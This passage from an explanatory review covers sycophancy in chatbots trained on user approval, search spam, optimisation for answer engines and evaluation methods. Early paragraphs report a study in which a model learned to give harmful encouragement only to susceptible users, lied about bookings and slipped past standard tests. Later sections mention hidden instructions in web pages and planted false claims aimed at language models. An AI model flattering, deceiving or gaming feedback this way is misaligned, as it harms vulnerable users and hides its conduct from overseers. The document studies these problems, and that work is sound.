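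Most real users would not reward such advice, so the researchers made only 2% of users in the drug-and-habit setting susceptible. The model could see notes on each user's character from earlier conversations. It learned to give harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and good advice to nearly everyone else. When a man described shouting at his staff and his wife, the model praised him for facing the problem if the notes called him independent, but told him his wife should be more submissive if they called him gullible.

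A hypothetical example shows how training on approval can favor harmful encouragement even when only 2% of users are susceptible to it. Suppose 90% of ordinary users approve of honest advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while for susceptible users the figures are 20% and 90%. Giving everyone honest advice earns an approval rate of 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 88.6%. Encouraging everyone earns only 11.6%, so training favors honesty if the model can't tell users apart. If it can, encouraging only the susceptible users raises approval to 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 90%. Training favors this despite the small gain because the reward includes no penalty for the harm.

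Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking people out of making them, for instance by warning a film fan that subtitles can be tiring. Standard tests missed the targeted behaviour. On one sycophancy test, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training with 2% susceptible users. When safety examples were added to training on susceptible users, the score in this setting fell to 0.06, an apparent improvement even though the harmful behaviour remained.

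All the users were simulated, which limits the result considerably. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and the notes made susceptible users easy to identify. Real people may reward bad advice less consistently, and they rate responses much less often. Williams and colleagues answer that their argument holds even if only a small minority of users give exploitable feedback, which seems plausible. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from Chai and Replika, two of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. Because there are so few cases and platforms disclose so little, this evidence justifies investigation but not much more.

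The experiment shows one advantage of paid raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't tailor them to a particular person.

### What flattering answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. Across several kinds of request for advice, the models approved about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Choosing only these posts exaggerates the contrast, because it sets the human approval rate at zero,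 and even an unbiased adviser would sometimes disagree with the forum. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

Two experiments then tested the effects of flattery. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the flattering version changed average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

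| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but still substantial for one short conversation. People nevertheless rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a chatbot on any of these three measures would be teaching it to flatter users.

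Both experiments compared a chatbot that agreed with one that didn't. Neither included a group that had no conversation, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from frank advice making them reconsider. The study also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not whether they apologised.

Evidence on longer use is less clear. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT through a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but lonely people may also use chatbots more. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, in which nine people were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI estimated in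 2025 that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With so many users, some would have become ill anyway, and neither figure shows how many became ill because of the chatbot.

### The commercial pressure

ChatGPT carried no advertising in April 2025, so the sycophantic update can't be blamed on advertisers. OpenAI still had strong reasons to want more use, because it needed investors' money for computing and was competing for users with Google and others. Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is reasonable, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments flattery also made people more willing to come back.

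The pressure continued after the rollback. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and outside psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In a December memo to staff, Altman called for "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI had by then adjusted its training to limit the influence of user feedback, and that Altman thought the worst effects were under control.

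Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman also delayed work on advertising and autonomous agents to focus on improving ChatGPT. The company began testing advertisements in early 2026, which gives it a more direct reason to value the time users spend. Agents raise a different problem, because someone who asks one to book a table usually sees only its report. An immediate thumbs-up therefore rewards a convincing report whether or not the booking exists. If the company waited until the evening of the meal to ask for a rating, the ratings would be much more reliable, but it would receive fewer of them, and later.

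After some customers complained that they wanted the flattering GPT-4o back, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers in August 2025, then retired it in February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Many of them protested, and some called the model a friend. The protesters had thought about what they wanted and said so publicly, so a simple split between impulsive clicks and considered wishes doesn't describe them. A company that withdraws a model for such users' own good needs a reason other than their stated preferences.

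### Where the comparison with feeds breaks down

People often ask a chatbot for something they can check. If code doesn't run or a translation makes no sense, the user can press thumbs-down, which OpenAI considers useful because it usually means something went wrong. A feed doesn't perform a task that users can check in this way. Chatbots lose this advantage when they give personal advice, because the user may never learn whether the answer was good. OpenAI admitted after the rollback that it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for such advice.

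Subscriptions also weaken the parallel. A subscriber pays the same for ten messages a month as for a thousand, and the company pays for the computing time each message uses, so it has little reason to prolong a conversation for its own sake. But it does need the subscriber to renew. In Chai's tests, the replies that did most to bring people back were not the ones that kept them talking longest, which is mildly encouraging. However, the problem in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the overfull crisp bowl arises even without advertisers, and the flattering GPT-4o also did well on return rates.

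The rewards also differ, because chatbot developers usually combine approval with separate rewards for safety and helpfulness. OpenAI also had written rules against sycophancy that it could cite when the update failed. It withdrew the update within days, whereas Facebook took about two years to cut the weight on reshares. OpenAI acted faster partly because users could see the flattery in their own conversations, while people scrolling through a feed can't see which posts a different weighting would have shown. The restored version's milder sycophancy attracted less attention and lasted for months.

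A feed can only show what other people have posted, which limits how closely it can fit one reader. If nobody has written that her plan for the flooded rooms is brilliant, the feed can't show her a post saying so. Chai's chatbot was partly limited in this way, because its scoring model could only choose among four replies. Reinforcement learning removes the limit by changing what the model writes, and a memory of earlier conversations lets the model adapt its reply to her.

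Conversations with a chatbot are also normally private. On a social network, someone may answer a bad post, and researchers can use a browser extension to compare what thousands of users see. With a chatbot, the user is best placed to notice that the advice is too agreeable, but may miss this because they enjoy the advice.

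## What happens when authors write for the ranking system?

Authors want readers, so they learn what a ranking system rewards and adapt their work to it, as video makers did with their thumbnails when YouTube ranked by clicks. Search engines have dealt with this the longest. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), define web spamming as actions meant to "mislead search engines into ranking some pages higher than they deserve". "Deserve" is the difficult word in this definition, because an author who writes a clearer title and one who hides popular search terms in white text on a white background both want to rank higher.

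### Keyword stuffing and link farms

Early web search engines mostly scored pages by their words, so some authors repeated the words people searched for, which is called keyword stuffing. If the score grows in proportion to the count, a page containing "flood" 100 times gets 100 times the credit of a page containing it once. A search engine can remove most of this gain by limiting the credit for repetition. One common formula, leaving aside page length, gives a word that occurs n times a credit of n/(n + 1.2), or 0.45 for one occurrence, 0.89 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Authors could still add popular words unrelated to the page.

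Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, added evidence from other people's pages. Their PageRank method, published in 1998, treats a link as a recommendation, which counts for more if it comes from a page that is itself well recommended. A page's PageRank is the share of time someone would spend on it if they followed a random link from each page with a probability of 85%, and otherwise jumped to a random page on the web. Page and Brin expected the method to be hard to manipulate, because authors can't easily get important pages to link to theirs.

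But authors can create any number of unimportant pages. Suppose a spammer builds a link farm of 1,000 pages that link only to one target page, which links back to all of them. Each farm page gets a little PageRank from the random jumps and passes most of it to the target. Even if nobody else links to the target, its PageRank is (1 + 0.85 × 1,000)/(1 + 0.85), or 460, times that of an average page.

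*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) restricts the imaginary reader's jumps to a small set of reputable sites that experts have checked by hand. She never reaches a farm that has no chain of links from a trusted site, so its 1,000 pages have no score to pass on. In tests on the AltaVista search engine's index, fewer than 200 trusted sites were enough to filter spam from a significant fraction of the web.

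Spammers then needed links from trusted sites. They posted them in blog comments, paid for them, or bought the lapsed web addresses of respectable organisations. In 2005 the main search engines introduced a tag that marks a link to be ignored, which blogs could apply to every link in their comments. Such measures never ended spam because, as Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* explains, a new page costs almost nothing and the web has no central authority to vouch for its authors. Search engines can rely on scarcer signals, such as domain registrations, but this only makes cheating more expensive. *Topical TrustRank* (2006) noted that no single method could detect every kind of spam. Search engines came to combine many signals and keep the details secret, while spammers tested what still worked.

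### Two writers and ten readers

Honest authors can also produce a poor collection. Suppose seven people search for topic M and three for topic N. Two equally good writers each write one page, and if they choose the same topic, they share its readers equally. The table shows how many readers the first and second writer get.

| | Second writes on M | Second writes on N |
|---|---|---|
| First writes on M | 3.5 and 3.5 | 7 and 3 |
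| First writes on N | 3 and 7 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

Each writer does better by writing about M, whatever the other does, so both choose M and the three readers who search for N find nothing. The search engine has still ranked the available pages as well as it could for every query, and everyone who searches for M gets a good page.

The engine can change this outcome by dividing the readers unevenly. If it sends 70% of M's readers to the first writer and 30% to the second, the second gets only 2.1 readers and does better by moving to N. All ten people then find a page. M's readers lose nothing, because the two pages on M were equally good, but the second writer gets 3 readers instead of 3.5 through no fault of their own.

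In the classic theory of retrieval, a search engine should rank the pages for each query by their probability of being relevant. In 2015, Ran Ben Basat, Moshe Tennenholtz and Oren Kurland proved that this can be a poor policy when authors revise their pages in response, and that adding some randomness to the ranking sometimes serves readers better overall. In 2018, Omer Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz showed that a recommender system that gives each user the best match can leave authors with no stable choice of what to produce, because each author's best choice keeps changing as the others adapt. Like propensity weighting, this idea reached a second field partly through someone who worked in both, in this case Tennenholtz.

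### Designing for creators as well as users

*Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2024) proposes designing recommenders for everyone they affect, including the people who make the content. Its example has eight users and two creators. Five users are closer in taste to the first creator and three to the second, and a creator who attracts fewer than four users gives up. If the recommender matches each user to the closest creator, the second creator gives up after one round, and the three users who preferred that creator are left with the first.

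Suppose each user gets 10 points from the closest creator, and the three stranded users get 4 each from the creator who remains. One of the first creator's five users likes both creators almost equally and would get 9 points from the second. Matching by taste gives 80 points in the first round and 5 × 10 + 3 × 4 = 62 in every later round. If the recommender sends the nearly indifferent user to the second creator, both creators stay, and the total is 79 in every round. That user loses a point each round, and the first creator loses a fifth of their audience.

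Boutilier and colleagues look for such arrangements in realistic cases using mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that produce good results when people act in their own interest and know things the rule-maker doesn't. The platform doesn't know, for example, that the second creator needs four users. If it asks, the creator has a reason to say five, although exaggerating might lead the platform to give up on the creator. A creator who splits an audience with another may also refuse the platform's suggestion to try something different, hoping that the other will take the risk.

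Platforms also know much more than creators about what people want. A creator with few viewers often can't tell whether nobody wants the subject, the work is bad or too many others offer the same thing. The platform can tell, and sharing what it knows would help creators who are guessing. It wouldn't help in the two-writer game, because both writers already know about the three unserved readers and still do better on M.

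The hardest problem is deciding whose losses are acceptable. Economists have proved that no rule for combining people's preferences meets every reasonable condition. Platforms also usually measure proxies, such as return visits, instead of how much people benefit, and a company that profits from the rules it writes is hardly a neutral designer. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a longer version of the proposal, says that few if any large platforms optimise for the whole system in this way. Both papers set out a research agenda, but neither tests it on a live service, so the case for the approach rests on simplified examples.

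### Writing for an answer engine

Answer engines, such as Perplexity and ChatGPT's search mode, use retrieval-augmented generation to write one answer from several web pages, usually with links to them. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimization" for rewriting pages to make them more prominent in these answers. They built a set of 10,000 queries and kept 1,000 for testing. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query, and it wrote an answer with citations. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages in one of nine ways and generated the answer again.

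The researchers measured a page's visibility by its share of the words in the answer, giving more weight to words near the beginning. In an answer of five sentences, a word in the first counts about 2.2 times as much as a word in the last. The shares of the five pages add up to 100. Before it was rewritten, the chosen page had an average share of 19.3. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2, a gain of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2. Keyword stuffing reduced it to 17.7.

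The "40%" figure that marketers often repeat measures how much of an answer cites a page that the engine has already found. It doesn't measure whether the engine would find the page or whether anyone would click on it. When Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages to cite more sources, the share of the answer citing the page that Google had ranked fifth rose by 115%, while the first-ranked page's share fell by 30%. They saw this as a chance for small sites to compete. But because the shares must add up to 100%, one site's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

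*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar rewrites on about 1,900 queries, covering product recommendations and questions, and measured whether the answer cited the page earlier. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject gave a statistically significant improvement, all involving products. The best rewrite moved a shop's product up by an average of 0.36 places. Putting the unchanged page first in the material given to the language model moved it up by 2.77 places, so ordinary search ranking still mattered far more. The gains from rewriting also shrank as more authors did it.

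Neither of these experiments tested whether the engine would still retrieve the rewritten page. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a complete system with 171,003 web pages. A rewritten page had to get through retrieval and reranking before it reached the language model. The table compares four rewrites across the three studies.

| Rewrite | Share of the answer, from 19.3 (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Places gained in citation order, web questions (Puerto and colleagues) | Change in how often answers cite the page (Kim and colleagues) |
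|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 27.2 | 0.00 | −7% |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | −0.53 | −4% |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | 0.03 | −4% |
| Improve fluency | 24.7 | 0.03 | −1% |

The results in the first two columns can both be right. Adding a quotation to a page gives the language model more to copy, so the page may take up more of the answer without appearing earlier in it. Puerto and colleagues suggest that the first study's position-weighted scores support their more pessimistic result, but those scores rose too. The studies also used different language models.

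Rewriting can hurt retrieval because it may remove the words people search for. In one case the language model replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines". Suppose a rewrite raises a retrieved page's chance of being cited in an answer from 30% to 40%, but lowers the page's chance of being retrieved from 50% to 35%. Its overall chance of being cited falls from 15% to 14%.

However, Kim and colleagues probably exaggerate the damage. They picked only pages that had reached the top ten, so a rewrite could push a page out but couldn't bring a new one in, and even a harmless change would look bad on this test. Their system also retrieved pages by matching words. When they used embeddings instead, the average loss at the retrieval stage fell from 9% to 2%.

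*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes another study, by Bajemon and Rochet, in which a page's relevance to the query predicted the order of citations much better than general scores of its quality, which were poor predictors. This is fairly reassuring, since an author who answers the question people are asking seems to have a better chance than one who follows a formula for writing for language models.

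### Tests on live engines

More elaborate methods do better than fixed recipes. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product description on a real website, the original and five rewritten by different methods. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank the six. CORE, a method that repeatedly revises a text according to how a language model ranks it, produced the top-ranked version for 66 to 76% of brands, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

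Several details make CORE's results less impressive. Its final revisions used ChatGPT's own rankings, which may have helped it on ChatGPT. Any two engines chose the same winner for only 49 to 66% of brands. When the researchers gave Gemini the links in one of two fixed orders, CORE's success rate fell to between 24 and 29%. Claude, which received the same texts directly instead of as web pages, usually ranked CORE last. The engines also received links to the products or to the brand's page, so the experiment didn't test whether they would find these pages themselves. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Martinez (2026) reviewed 45 earlier studies and found no technique with a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether engines find a page.

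Some of the rewriting was also dishonest. The instructions for adding statistics allowed hypothetical data, and a checking program flagged unsupported numbers in all 80 resulting descriptions, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". Some authors go further and hide instructions to the language model in their pages, an attack that engines have to defend against.

Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, estimated how common such optimisation has become. They trained a detector on pages with and without known rewrites, then ran it on 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.9%. Among pages that listed the date they were last changed, the flagged share rose from 7.0% for those dated 2024 to 16.4% for those dated 2026.

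These figures are rough, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary pages, those errors would account for more than half of the 8.9%. The detector also makes more mistakes on AI-written text, so part of the rise may reflect the general spread of AI writing. Chu and colleagues also describe a trick that search engineers would recognise as a small link farm, in which someone publishes a false claim on one site and cites it from another to convince a language model that the claim has support.

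### Influence without a visit

A search engine lists competing pages separately, so the woman by the river can see that one result comes from the council and another from a firm that sells pumps. An answer engine merges them into a single text. If the firm claims on its page that flooded walls need professional drying equipment, the answer may repeat this as neutral advice. Even when the answer links to the firm, she has to follow the link to learn who made the claim. Martinez points out that an answer can also paraphrase a page without linking to it. The firm then influences her even though she never visits its site.

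People seem to click less when they get an answer. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of Google searches without an AI summary. In searches with one, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% and on a link inside the summary in only 1%. The comparison is observational, and the two kinds of search differ. In one 2026 study that Martinez reviews, Google showed a summary for 13.7% of trending queries overall but 64.7% of those phrased as questions, and a short factual question may need no click even without a summary.

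Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third in a year, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat that the Reuters Institute published in January 2026. AI summaries may not explain all of the fall. Google said in August 2025 that the total number of clicks it sent to websites was roughly stable. Google's statement and the Chartbeat data could both be true if people had moved from news sites to forums and videos.

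Rewriting pages has not been shown to win the visits back. The best study Martinez found followed one website that had rewritten some of its pages for answer engines. Visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold in total, but they also rose 3.5-fold on pages nobody had rewritten, because more people were using ChatGPT. After allowing for this, the estimated effect was a 1.8-fold increase, and a check on an earlier period suggested that chance could still explain it.

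Fewer visits also change the two-writer game. Suppose writing a page costs as much as two visits bring in. Before answer engines, both writers made a profit on M, with 3.5 visits each, and a page on N would also have been profitable, with 3. If answers halve the visits, two writers on M get 1.75 each and lose money, so one of them stops. The other then gets 3.5 and continues. Topic N now brings in only 1.5 visits, so nobody will write about it even without competition, and the engine can't change that by dividing M's readers differently. The engine also has only one page on M left, so it can't check that page against another.

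This calculation applies to authors who earn their money from visits, such as a local newspaper that sells advertising. The firm that sells pumps earns money when people follow its advice, so it will keep writing whether or not they visit. If answer engines reduce visits without paying for what they use, the pages they learn from could increasingly come from people with something to sell. Payment might prevent this. Martinez describes a 2026 model in which citations and compensation together keep authors writing, although the result depends on assumptions about how authors compete.

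## How do the fields tell whether a system has improved?

To find out whether a remedy for biased clicks, feedback loops or spam improves a system, researchers can use offline evaluation, which tests the system on recorded data without showing its output to live users, or they can run an A/B test. Most academic work relies on offline evaluation because it takes few resources and other researchers can repeat it. But the recorded data mostly cover what earlier systems returned, so the evaluation is unfair to a system that finds something new.

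### Pooling and the documents nobody judged

The Cranfield collection had only 1,400 papers, so people could check every paper against every query. By 1998 the main collection at TREC, the shared experiments that Harman started, held about half a million documents. Checking them all against fifty queries would have taken about 26 million judgements.

TREC's assessors needed to make only about 80,000 relevance judgments because of a method called pooling, which Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed in 1975. Each participating group submits a ranked list of documents for every query. The organisers merge the top documents from each list, often the first 100, into a pool, and the assessors judge only the pool. Later users of the collection normally count every unjudged document as irrelevant.

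Judging only a pool of the participating systems' top-ranked documents is reasonable if the systems are varied, because the pool misses a relevant document only if all of them ranked it low. In 1998 Justin Zobel found that TREC's pools had probably missed many relevant documents, but that comparisons between systems still seemed reliable. The risk is greater for a later system that works on different principles, because it may retrieve relevant documents that the pool missed.

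Suppose a new system returns ten documents for a query. The assessors judged four of them relevant and two irrelevant, and never saw the other four. Counting the unjudged documents as irrelevant gives a measured precision of 0.4, but the true precision could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. An older system contributed to the pool of documents to be judged, so the assessors judged all ten of its documents. They found five relevant, which makes its precision exactly 0.5. The older system scores higher, although the new one is better if at least two of its four unjudged documents are relevant. Leaving out the unjudged documents gives the new system 4/6, or 0.67, but this assumes that unjudged documents are relevant as often as judged ones.

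If only word-matching systems built the pool, for example, a newer system gets no credit for finding the Mill Lane bulletin by its meaning.

This problem is worse in recommendation. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) points out that offline tests reward a recommender for finding items that the user found anyway. Even with propensity weighting, they can't reward it for a better item that had no chance of reaching the user. A search researcher can at least pay someone to read the four unjudged documents, but a recommendation has no query for an outsider to judge it by.

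### Search results that did not add up

A fixed collection should at least let researchers compare systems from different years. *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009) made that comparison using 108 SIGIR and CIKM papers, published between 1998 and 2008, that tested search systems on TREC collections.

Their main measure was mean average precision. For one query, it takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document and averages these values, with a zero for every relevant document the system missed. If three documents are relevant and a system puts two of them at ranks 1 and 4 but misses the other, it scores (1/1 + 2/4 + 0)/3, or 0.5. The final score is the average over all queries.

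Scores on the standard search tasks showed no upward trend over the decade, although many of the papers claimed significant improvements. Only three papers reported a higher score than the best automatic system in the original TREC round. Terrier, a free search program released in 2005, scored higher on the 1998 collection than all but four of the results researchers had published since then.

The top score among many TREC entries is partly luck, so it is a harsh standard for later systems. But later researchers had years to study the relevance judgements, which the original entrants had not seen.

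Researchers can make real gains without improving on the best known system. In a hypothetical example, the best system scores 0.30, and two researchers each start with one that scores 0.20. One raises the score to 0.22 with a thesaurus, and the other raises it to 0.23 with better word weights. Both gains may be statistically significant, but neither result comes near 0.30, and the best system may gain nothing from either change because it already handles the queries they fix. The 108 papers were also difficult to compare because they used 83 variants of 11 basic collections.

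The plateau doesn't show that search research was worthless, because scores for one web task, finding the key pages on a topic, rose over the same period. Word matching may also have been near its limit on the older collections, since the large gains of 2019 came from BERT, a different kind of method. The more damaging finding is that reviewers kept accepting improvements over weak baselines (the older systems that authors choose for comparison) and that researchers hardly noticed the lack of overall progress.

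Lin (2018), in an opinion piece for SIGIR's newsletter, thought that natural language processing was better at preventing unfair comparisons. Papers in that field tended to reprint the best earlier scores alongside their own, so reviewers would probably have rejected a comparison with hand-picked weak systems.

### Neural recommenders and neglected rivals

Recommendation researchers found a similar problem ten years after the study of search. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach looked at 18 neural methods from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort. They then tried 35 settings on each data set for each of several older methods, such as averaging similar users' ratings, and compared these methods with the seven.

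Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural methods. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not always beat a well-tuned linear model. The table shows results for two of the neural methods. The hit rate is the share of tests in which the top five recommendations included an item that the researchers had held back.

| Neural method | Data set | Its hit rate | Best simpler method's hit rate |
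|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative memory networks | Scientific papers (CiteULike) | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| Collaborative memory networks | Product reviews (Epinions) | 0.420 | 0.543 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | Images (Pinterest) | 0.702 | 0.711 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | Films (MovieLens) | 0.549 | 0.559 |

On the product reviews, the best method was to recommend the most popular items to everyone.

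The main cause was that authors had tuned their own methods carefully but had barely tuned the competing ones. Neural collaborative filtering then became a standard baseline, so later authors could claim progress by beating it. There were also plain errors. The code for two methods used the test results to decide when to stop training. A third method had done very well on a published test set with an unusually high share of popular films, but on random test sets it did no better than recommending the most popular films.

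In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues extended the study and found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. Jannach and his collaborators did much of this work, but others have found the same problem. In 2020 Steffen Rendle and colleagues at Google reported that well-tuned matrix factorisation beat neural collaborative filtering.

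In *Diffusion Models for Recommendation*, Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) tested four recommenders from SIGIR 2023 and 2024 that use diffusion, the method behind many image generators. Older methods beat all four, and the researchers mostly failed to reproduce the published scores. For one recommender, they matched only one of 18. They ran the new recommenders with the published settings but tuned the older methods more thoroughly, so the comparison tests the original claims and doesn't show the best that diffusion models could do.

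All these checks are themselves offline. They show that the evidence for the neural methods was weak, but they can't show which recommendations people would prefer.

### Accurate but not useful

The GroupLens researchers McNee, Riedl and Konstan questioned accuracy as a goal in their 2006 paper, *Being Accurate Is Not Enough*. They objected, among other things, that standard measures score each item separately, although people receive a list. If a reader would click on any of ten reports of the same flood, a list of all ten gets a perfect score. A list with one report, the road closures and some unrelated news might serve her better but score lower. They wanted researchers to judge whole lists and to consider whether recommendations pleasantly surprise users and meet their needs. A new user, for instance, may first want familiar items as a sign that the system can be trusted.

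Nineteen years later, Said and colleagues restated the complaint in nearly the same words. They argue that the measures have changed, but researchers still assume that past behaviour records stable preferences and that predicting it successfully means success for the user. They cite a review of evaluation research from 2017 to 2022, in which 32% of papers used a single measure and over 70% used three or fewer. They also report that peer reviewers have objected to user studies for not improving an algorithm.

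Their paper is deliberately provocative and passes quickly over some real changes. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025), for example, found that research had become easier to reproduce over the past decade, even though researchers still neglected to tune their baselines. But sharing code can't solve the problem McNee and colleagues described, because it lets other people confirm that a system predicts the next click, but not whether that prediction is useful.

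### The Bing bug

A live test shows people the new system's own choices, which avoids the problem of unjudged items, but it can still favour the worse system. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test on Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug appeared to serve both goals.

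People who had not found what they wanted searched again and clicked on more advertisements, which had become more relevant by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues expected such users to move to a competitor eventually, turning the gains into losses.

To find a better measure, they split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session)

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. If 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, they make 20,000 queries a month. Suppose a bug forces them to make 2.2 queries per session. The total rises to 22,000, which looks like growth. If they then start going elsewhere and have only 8 sessions a month, the total falls to 17,600.

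The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show whether the system has improved. The number of queries per session is ambiguous, because people make more queries when they are struggling and fewer when they give up. The number of sessions per user is the best measure of the three, since satisfied people have a reason to come back. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count completed tasks, but had no good way to identify them.

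Measuring sessions per user has drawbacks too. For some of Bing's key measures, including this one, running a test for longer did not narrow the margin of error, so small harms could go unnoticed. The measure also suits search better than some other products, because someone who returns to a search engine usually has a new question and could easily ask it elsewhere. But people also came back more often to the flattering version of ChatGPT, which did well in OpenAI's A/B tests, so a high return rate can reflect a pleasant product as well as a useful one.

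### Language models as judges

A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so every answer is like a document that no one has judged. Paying people to judge them all would be slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model instead. Search researchers have started to use language models to judge documents too.

There is a strong case for using language models to judge relevance when the alternative is to count unjudged documents as irrelevant. A model could judge the four unjudged documents in the earlier example almost immediately. Paul Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2023 that Bing was using language models to label relevance on a large scale. The models' labels matched searchers' own labels better than outside contractors' labels did, and cost a fraction as much. However, even simple rewording of the instructions changed the models' accuracy.

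In January 2023, 38 researchers at a Dagstuhl seminar discussed which parts of evaluation people should keep doing themselves. *Report on the Dagstuhl Seminar on Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models could help human assessors by summarising documents or highlighting passages. It also warns that a model with biased training data will carry its biases into the evaluation, and that some false statements are so convincing that only an expert reading carefully will notice them.

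Ian Soboroff, who works on TREC, made a more basic objection in 2024. If a model's judgements define the right answers, no system can score higher than one that always agrees with the model. Suppose the judge labels 100 documents and gets 10 wrong. A system that classifies all 100 correctly agrees with the judge on only 90. A system that uses the same model as the judge can agree on all 100, although it is right on only 90. The less accurate system then gets the higher score, and testing on more documents would not correct the error.

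Human judges also make mistakes, but a search engine is unlikely to make exactly the same ones. An automated judge may share the system's errors, a problem that rarely arose with older test collections. People could check a sample of the automated judgements to find out how common the errors are and whether they favour one kind of system.

Model judges can also have position bias, a flaw familiar from click data. In a 2023 study of models as judges of chatbot answers, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons, leaving out ties, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. But when the researchers gave GPT-4 two similar answers and then swapped their order, it reached the same verdict only 65% of the time. When its verdict changed, it usually favoured whichever answer came first. The standard remedy is to run each comparison in both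 orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. This is simpler than correcting clicks because a model can judge the same pair twice.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began as a research project in 2023, relies on human votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 17-point lead should win about 52%. Because visitors keep writing new prompts, developers can't simply train a model to memorise the test.

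*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that large companies had an unfair advantage on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The researchers found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released, and that Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

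Choosing the highest of many scores overstates quality even if all the versions are equally good. If luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points, a single version's score is right on average, but the highest of 27 will be about 10 points too high. This is a familiar mistake, closely related to using the test results to decide when to stop training.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give two estimates that can't both be right: a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and a gain of about 50 points from 20. The leaderboard's operators, now a company called Arena, replied that the original simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

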